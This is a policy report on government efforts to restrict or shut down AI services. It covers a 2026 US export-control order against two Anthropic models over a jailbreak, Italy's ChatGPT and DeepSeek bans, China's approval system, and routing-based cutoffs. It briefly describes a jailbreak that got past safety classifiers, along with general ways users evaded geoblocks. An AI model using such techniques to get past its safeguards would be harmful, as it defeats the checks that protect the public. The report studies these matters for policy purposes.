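Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, gave the fullest public explanation that weekend. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and he accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety.

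In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that letters of this kind did not need such a review.

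The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If the jailbreak gave the public Mythos-level hacking abilities, attackers could start using them immediately, while repairing the world's software would take months. An official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, which would explain why the order covered only one company.

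Anthropic disputed the facts. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no frontier company could release anything if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

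Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If those tests were sound, the example in Amazon's report was not dangerous. But they are weaker evidence about the technique, which got past the classifiers even if the result was harmless. It matters more whether the technique would also have worked for more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it didn't, and that it exposed only routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution, though the company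 had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards it had before and after the incident and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for Kessler, who had pointed to CAISI as the department's body for assessing such risks. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong and still not strong enough for a very dangerous model.

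The sides also disagree about what the government knew before the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, while another source close to the company said only that officials had been notified and did not object. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a *Financial Times* article reprinted in the *Irish Times*, reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch. If so, the department reversed its decision within days.

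Unnamed officials complained mainly that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. The administration said the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth connected the two, writing that events proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of his department.

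### The talks and the restoration

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. Members of Congress also began to ask questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter sent to Lutnick on 18 June, said that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls.

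On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

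A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was at first available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about adding more. Officials therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

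By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. If officials had really demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak, they accepted much less than that.

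The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A common scale would shorten the next dispute, though officials may not want to rely on one written by the companies they are judging.

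### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown

The order restricted access to the two models by nationality, but it did not tell Anthropic to turn them off. The company took them offline because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Suppose a law firm in Chicago had built Fable 5 into its document-search software. When a lawyer types a question, Anthropic can see which firm's account the request comes from and roughly where the connection starts, but not whether the lawyer is an American or a Canadian on a work visa. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that some requests come from autonomous agents or internal tools that pass along other people's questions,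 so the person behind a request may not have logged in.

Anthropic might have violated the order each time it let a foreign user through, but it could cut off Americans without violating it. With penalties possible and no time to build a system for checking users, cutting off everybody was the safest choice. With a few months' notice, the company might have had business customers certify which of their staff were eligible. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

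The government may have wanted a complete shutdown from the start. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that a ban on foreign users would achieve this. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* describes the order as a disputed safety measure, and says it probably singled out foreigners only because export control was the only legal tool available. These explanations are compatible, and both fit Sacks's account that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it altogether.

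No internet provider, domain name registry or content delivery network had to block anything. A network cutoff would have taken down Anthropic's other models, which the government had no complaint about, and could have failed to stop people who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The shutdown is strong evidence that the US government can stop a commercial AI service within hours if the developer obeys. Anthropic had good reasons to obey even though it thought the order was wrong. It had just raised $65 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American courts could easily reach its executives and property. A foreign developer with none of these reasons might have ignored the order.

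The order also required less than many of the proposed shutdown powers would. It did not forbid Anthropic to train models or require it to delete any weights, and customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 while the two models were offline. Keeping foreign staff away from the models for long would have been much more damaging. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that applying the same rule to every American developer could make frontier development unprofitable and perhaps even illegal, because so many of its workers are foreigners.

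The order's success is poor evidence about how to stop open-weight models or runaway agents, because nobody had published either model's weights and neither model was resisting shutdown.

The order also disrupted security work, because some organisations had been using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems and lost access for two weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the *Financial Times* that export controls were a poor choice because they took the model away from allied governments just when those governments were supposed to be using it for defence.

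### The approval system around the order

Ten days before the first letter, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

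Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This disclaimer didn't stop Commerce from relying on export-control law, because it covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves any power that Congress has already given to a department. The administration's later actions did contradict the disclaimer politically, and the Center for American Progress calls the contradiction stark.

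Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order. But the agencies had until 1 August to write the framework, so on 12 June the company had no finished procedure to follow. At most, it could have cooperated more with the order's general aims.

OpenAI soon had to deal with the same officials. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Its announcement called the restriction a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

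The administration declined to publish the finished framework in August, and several senators then wrote to ask for details. Outsiders can't check which tests a model has to pass, how long officials may take or how they choose the trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but secrecy would make such favouritism harder to detect.

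On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by violating it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Neither step gave the government a new legal power to refuse a release.

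### Whether this is licensing without a statute

Critics of quite different kinds say the government now has a de facto licensing system. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, which calls for binding federal rules, applies the term to the Anthropic order and the request to OpenAI together, although the two actions were legally very different.

The June letter imposed a licensing requirement. It told Anthropic to apply for a licence, without which the company could not lawfully supply foreign users. Lutnick described the result as approval in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

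Lutnick cited a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, so "without a statute" is less accurate. The dispute is about whether the act covers what he did. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner.

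The department could reply that access to a model is more than a service, because a rival can collect huge numbers of the model's answers and use them to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version, but export rules don't treat sharing the finished version with a foreigner in the United States as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

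Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which left a judge little reason to rule on the order.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, so it was not a licence. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit, telling the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

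In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy describes other pressures that don't depend on a threat. Because the hacking tests are classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by going to the government. A developer that takes part can also help choose who gets early access. Reddy says a company might decline, betting that the government won't escalate, but thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service, however, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers stay out of it.

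"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on companies that sell frontier models abroad, but that pressure is narrower than the licensing systems in the bills before Congress. The executive order covers models with advanced hacking abilities and doesn't let the government stop a company from training one. It also lacks the protections for developers that a licensing statute could include. The government gave no reasons in its letter to Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

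Critics disagree about what should replace this arrangement. Anthropic, Transformer and ARI want Congress to write rules for blocking dangerous models. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to officials having a kill switch at all, because all software has vulnerabilities and developers routinely fix them. A law of the kind the first group wants would make R Street's complaint worse, because it would write the kill switch into statute.

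The arrangement also depends on companies not testing the government's authority in court. If a developer refused a request, received a letter like Anthropic's and sued, a judge might have to decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. If the judge decided that it isn't, the Commerce Department would lose the power that makes its requests hard to refuse, unless Congress gave it a new one.

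## What happened when countries required approval for AI services or blocked them

The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic is an American company that chose to obey. Other governments have had to deal with AI services run from abroad. Italy acted against two foreign chatbots under the same privacy law, with quite different results. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023. Researchers have also measured what programmers and scientists did when they had no lawful access to ChatGPT.

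### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data until it complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models.

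A chatbot has to process what users type to answer them, so the order amounted to a ban. Il Foglio (2023) reported that the Garante's president had issued it alone under an emergency procedure. The order would have lapsed if the authority's four-member board had not confirmed it within a month.

OpenAI itself stopped serving users in Italy and told the Garante that it wanted to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante therefore did not need Italian internet providers to block anything. On 11 April its board issued a second order and promised to suspend the ban if OpenAI took the required measures by 30 April (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI published a clearer privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Access returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante did not issue its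 decision in the investigation until 2 November of the following year (Garante Privacy, 2024).

The ban therefore led OpenAI to make changes long before the Garante decided whether the company had broken the law. OpenAI probably complied so quickly because it wanted to keep its Italian customers and because other European regulators could have copied the order.

### What Italian programmers did

The ban created a natural experiment, because Italian programmers lost access to ChatGPT while programmers in nearby countries kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users' output on the working days from 27 to 30 March with their output from 3 to 6 April in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. If output changed in Italy but not in the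 other countries, the ban was the likely cause.

The study found no significant change in the overall output of Italian users, except in closing issues (resolving reported bugs and requests). About 1.4% of users in the sample closed an issue on a given day, and the ban lowered that share by roughly 0.45 percentage points in Italy.

Less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code, but acknowledge that it may just have distracted them. Either way, results from the chatbot of early 2023 are weak evidence of what programmers would lose today.

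A more alarming claim, that the ban cut Italian output by about half, comes from the first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which covered about 8,200 users. The figure refers only to the chance that a user published a finished release of a program, which fell by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days and appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

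The 2023 version is more useful on how people got round the ban. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which relays a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that it appears to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the pattern in other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google's index of these searches was 52 points above that estimate. The index measures searches relative to their own peak, not the share of Italians who looked for a VPN. The effect faded over the next three days.

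They also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but use of its "bridges", which are unlisted entry points, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky think Italians chose bridges so that ChatGPT would be less likely to refuse them. That explanation is doubtful, because OpenAI was doing the blocking itself and could see only where traffic left the network, which a bridge doesn't change. A bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider.

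Kreitmeir and Raschky also had no daily figures for VPN use, and some people who searched for a VPN may not have used one. The small effect on output could mean that most programmers soon got back into ChatGPT, or that they had never depended on it much. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also stayed available throughout the ban. But novices' output did change, so the ban probably kept some of them off ChatGPT for a few days.

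### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante tried a similar order on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not cooperate. DeepSeek's chatbot had attracted millions of downloads within days. The Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained about how DeepSeek handled personal data (Bird & Bird, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected through the website and the app, and on what legal basis (datenschutz notizen).

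The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Italy's data protection authority called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January 2025 ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2025).

The Garante had a strong legal case. Romano explains that it relied on the part of EU privacy law that covers companies outside Europe, and that it treated the vague reply as a separate breach of the duty to cooperate with regulators. But legal jurisdiction did not give the Garante control over servers in China.

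The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January, the day before the order. That stopped new downloads but did not remove the app from phones that already had it, and the website stayed reachable from Italy at least for a time. In June, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about false answers, which suggests that people in Italy could still use it. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the Garante also asked the government to block the app. Italy already makes internet providers block pirate sites, so it had the technical means.

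DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order. Italians could still download them, or use a copy run by an American or European company. The order did not cover this because it concerned what two companies did with Italians' data, and somebody who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. That can satisfy a privacy regulator, but the order would have done very little to address concerns about what the model could do.

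### China's approval system

China's rules are the largest working example of compulsory approval for AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use AI without offering it publicly. Under the measures, a Chinese developer needs permission to launch a public chatbot but not to train a model or use it internally.

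The process is officially called "filing", but it is a licence in practice. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment as well as file, and it cannot lawfully open to the public until the filing is complete.

Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, describes two procedures in China. A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must file with the national regulator. A company whose app only sends requests to another company's filed model can register with the regulator's local office. Sabio writes for a consultancy that helps foreign companies apply, and he warns that companies that wait until after development to file may find that their model or company structure cannot qualify.

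The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Earlier figures are in Sabio's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Total by the end of | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
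| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator approved 133 services in September and October, or just over two a day. As ABC Color points out, the regulator counts services, so the totals do not show how many models or companies there are. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026), so the approval system has not prevented a mass market. The system may still have slowed companies down. The totals leave out applications that the regulator refused and those that companies abandoned or never made.

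The checks mostly concern a model's output. The measures require services to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid content that incites subversion, damages the national image or promotes terrorism, among other things. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed targets. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and answer at least 95% of those on another. The second list included Chinese politics and history, so a developer could not pass by making the model avoid these subjects altogether.

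The campaign group Human Rights in China (2026) argues that the authorities are increasingly building political requirements into the design of AI systems. China's experience suggests that a government can process hundreds of licence applications a year without stopping the industry, but also that it can use the licence to control what a model says about the government. Approval is also weak evidence that a model is safe in the sense Anderljung and colleagues meant, because a model can give approved answers about Chinese history and still be very good at hacking.

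Many smaller operators launch without approval. The Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reports that a campaign begun in April removed more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, and the figure is the regulator's own. The campaign had other targets besides failure to register, so the figure does not show how many products lacked approval. But Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review, lists missing filings as one of the two main reasons for penalties in 2025. Intermediaries do much of the policing. Huawei, for example, checks AI registrations before allowing an app into its store.

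### The filter on foreign services

China's approval system would be much weaker if people could easily use foreign chatbots, so Article 20 of the 2023 measures has the regulator tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. China already had the means to do this through its national filter, often called the Great Firewall, which gives false answers to DNS lookups, drops traffic to listed addresses and interrupts connections to forbidden sites. In early 2023, officials also told large Chinese technology companies not to offer ChatGPT through their own products.

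A foreign company can still enter if it accepts the conditions for approval. Apple completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to the Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*, and will give Chinese users access to Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The filter makes approval more valuable because approved companies face fewer foreign competitors.

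### Companies that refuse whole countries

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, so a user in Beijing has to get past both the Chinese filter and OpenAI's own block. The filter inspects traffic leaving China, and a VPN can disguise where that traffic is going. OpenAI sees the address a request seems to come from, and can also check the customer's phone number and payment card. Early users needed both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps after it kept detecting requests from China through its programming interface.

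Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. Without this change, a Chinese company could have avoided the rule by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. But ownership rules work only if the customer is honest or the supplier investigates. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through businesses that resell access. If that is accurate, the customers Anthropic most wanted to exclude were still using Claude on a large scale.

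### Scientists without legal access

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tried to measure how well these restrictions worked on scientists. They could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they looked for signs of it in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. The polished versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The classifier also flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, which is roughly its rate of false alarms.

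The researchers estimated that by August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11% from countries where it was legal. After adjusting for subject and month, they found that papers on which no author had legal access were 7.9 percentage points more likely to show these signs in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points more likely in a sample made up largely of physics, mathematics and computer science. They found no significant difference in either group of subjects during the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it was the only major public chatbot.

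Higher use in the restricted countries does not show that prohibition makes people use ChatGPT more. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China, where scientists have a strong reason to want help with written English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. But China and South Korea differ in many other ways that might affect demand. The later months are also harder to interpret because Baidu opened its legal chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, although the gap had already appeared by then.

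Another weakness of the method is that it detects whether somebody used ChatGPT on an abstract, not how much they used it overall. A biologist who borrowed a colleague's account for ten minutes counts the same as one who used ChatGPT all day, so the restrictions could have cut total use substantially without changing this measure. The results do show that many scientists in restricted countries could get at least occasional help from ChatGPT, but the paper's claim that geographic restriction "has proven ineffective in science" is too strong. Bao and colleagues point to a trade in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers that grew up soon after ChatGPT's launch. Their data end in March 2024, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's tougher measures that July worked better.

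### Whom a block stops

Blocks usually only delay individuals who badly want a service. In Italy, the surge in VPN searches ended within a working week. Chinese scientists still used ChatGPT despite a permanent block by two parties, though they may have had to pay a reseller or put up with losing accounts.

Businesses are easier to stop than individuals. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their equipment. A company that builds a product on a foreign model also needs a contract and a reliable account, so a Chinese bank, for example, could hardly run its customer service through accounts bought from a stranger.

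A block probably also stops many casual users, because someone who wants a recipe or a birthday poem can use a search engine or, in China, an approved chatbot. But this is partly guesswork, since both studies were of skilled professionals with an unusual need for the tool.

Blocking therefore reduces a company's sales more effectively than it prevents access to its model. The threat of losing a market can make a developer change its product, as OpenAI did for Italy. But blocking most users isn't enough to prevent someone from using a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, because a single attacker with a VPN and a borrowed account could still do either.

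## Cutting off networks by routing, and the record of national shutdowns

The Italian and Chinese blocks kept local users from reaching an AI service that the rest of the world could still reach. A routing cutoff could make a company's computers unreachable from everywhere. Nobody controls all the internet's routes, so how widely a cutoff works depends on which networks refuse to carry the company's traffic.

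### How a route spreads and disappears

BGP works without a central map. When a network announces its addresses, its neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, so within minutes almost every network has a route to them. A network that receives several routes often uses the cheapest or shortest and keeps the others in reserve. Withdrawals spread the same way.

Suppose an AI company called Target runs its own network and pays two providers, North and South, to connect it to the internet. Both also connect to Backbone, a large carrier that serves Home, a household internet provider. Backbone receives a route to Target from each provider and uses the one from North, so Home's traffic reaches Target through Backbone and North.

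A government then orders North to drop Target. North notifies Backbone that it no longer has a path to Target, and Backbone switches to South. Home's customers might notice a short pause. If South drops Target as well, Backbone has no path left and notifies Home. Target's computers are still running, but nobody outside its own network can reach them.

Refusals by networks further from Target have less effect. If Home discards traffic for Target, only Home's customers lose access. If Backbone does so, Home's customers lose access unless Home has another connection, but the customers of North and South keep theirs. BGP has no message that lets Backbone order North to drop Target. Backbone could threaten to stop exchanging any traffic with North, but that would punish North's other customers.

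Some networks are much easier to cut off than Target. Qrator Labs' *Resilience of national Internet segments in 2024* reports that about 41% of internet providers had only one upstream operator for IPv4, the older and still standard address system, so that operator's refusal to carry their traffic would disconnect them. An extra cable to another network doesn't always provide another route. Networks usually pass on routes from their own providers and peers (networks that exchange traffic without payment) only to paying customers, because otherwise they would carry other networks' traffic without being paid. Two large carriers, Hurricane Electric and Cogent, have long had no direct connection for the newer IPv6 addresses, and some users can't reach certain sites as a result.

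A government might go to the biggest carriers instead of pursuing every provider. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018) found that 30 networks lay on about 90% of the paths that traffic took to popular websites when nobody was blocking it. If all 30 refused to carry one company's traffic, some of it would move to paths that avoided them, so they would probably stop less than 90%. The networks also belong to companies in different countries, and those companies would not all have to obey the same government.

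### Facebook in 2021 and YouTube in 2008

On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally took itself offline. A faulty configuration change cut the links between its data centres. Facebook later explained that its DNS servers had then withdrawn their own routes, as they do automatically when they lose contact with the data centres. Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes the outage as seen from Cloudflare. Other Facebook addresses still had routes, but browsers and apps couldn't look up Facebook's domain names to find them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable worldwide within minutes and stayed that way for about five and a half hours.

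Facebook's own staff had to repair the fault, which was difficult because it had also disrupted their internal systems. People kept reloading pages and apps kept retrying, so DNS resolvers around the world received 30 times as many queries as usual. Cloudflare's resolver kept working, though it responded more slowly to a small fraction of requests. Suddenly cutting off a popular AI service could cause a similar surge, since many programs would automatically repeat their failed requests.

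Facebook disappeared so quickly because its own network stopped announcing some of its addresses. A government could get the same result from an AI company that complied with its orders, though that company could more easily switch off the model.

The YouTube accident began on 24 February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to stop Pakistanis from reaching the site. According to RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to 256 addresses that included YouTube's, and its international provider, PCCW Global, passed it on to the rest of the world. YouTube was announcing a larger range of 1,024 addresses, and routers choose the most specific route, so they preferred Pakistan Telecom's. Within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it would, and networks around the world were sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

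Those networks could have rejected the route, since Pakistan Telecom had no control over them. After about 80 minutes, YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, and then smaller blocks within them. The false route disappeared after a little over two hours, when PCCW stopped passing it on. In NANOG's *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008), a discussion among network operators, one participant proposed rejecting every route through Pakistan Telecom until it fixed the mistake. That would also have hurt other Pakistani networks that depended on the company. PCCW instead withdrew Pakistan Telecom's own routes and kept carrying those of the other networks.

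CircleID blamed the accident on transitive trust, meaning that each network relied on what its neighbour had accepted from somebody else. It argued that providers should limit the announcements they accept from customers. Networks now have better checks. According to Qrator Labs, about 54% of routes had signed records of which network may announce them by 2024. A government that deliberately announced an AI company's addresses as its own would therefore probably have less success than Pakistan Telecom had by accident. The announcement would also disrupt the company's service in countries that had not agreed to a cutoff.

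### Countries that went offline

Governments have much more practice at disconnecting their own populations. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, an essay written with Zach Rosson of the digital rights group Access Now, reports 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024 and at least 244 more in 2025 by the time of writing. Many of these affected only a region, mobile phones or particular apps. Governments enforced the larger ones in the table in different ways.

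| Shutdown | Length | How it worked | What stayed connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, January 2011 | Just over five days | Providers withdrew their routes | One smaller provider for several days; calls to foreign dial-up services |
| Iran, November 2019 | About six days | Some routes withdrawn, other traffic discarded | Parts of the domestic network |
| Iran, September 2022 | About 100 hours over two weeks | Nightly mobile shutdowns | Fixed lines |
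| Iran, June 2025 | One to two weeks | Filtering at the national gateway | Selected domestic services; about a tenth of foreign traffic |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Two days | Government order | Some radio and satellite links |
| Iran, January 2026 | About two and a half weeks | Traffic discarded at the gateway | A few state and approved connections |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | 87 days | Traffic discarded at the gateway | Domestic network, state infrastructure and exempted users |

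Egypt's government needed only to instruct a handful of companies to cut off internet access, but according to Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, it took several days to find and close the last connections. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, without counting losses to industries such as tourism. GZERO Media's *How To Kill The Internet* says the shutdown only hardened opposition to President Hosni Mubarak, who resigned nine days after service returned.

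Iran has since developed a more flexible method, in which its state-owned gateway keeps announcing routes to Iran but discards the traffic that arrives. Nearly all the country's international traffic passes through this gateway, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the share of Iranian address blocks visible in the world's routing tables fell from 85% to 55% in the 2019 shutdown. In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, which used the newer method, the share stayed between 80% and 88%.

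In the five-network example, this would mean that North kept offering a path to Target but discarded everything sent along it. The route would still appear to work, so nothing would prompt Backbone to switch to South. Target could fix this by no longer announcing itself through North, but most Iranian networks had no second provider outside the state's control. The method also makes exceptions easy, because the gateway can let approved traffic through and discard the rest.

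Iran's first shutdown of 2026 began on 8 January, during mass protests. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) found in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that traffic started to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give favoured users unfiltered access, all of which they normally try to protect.

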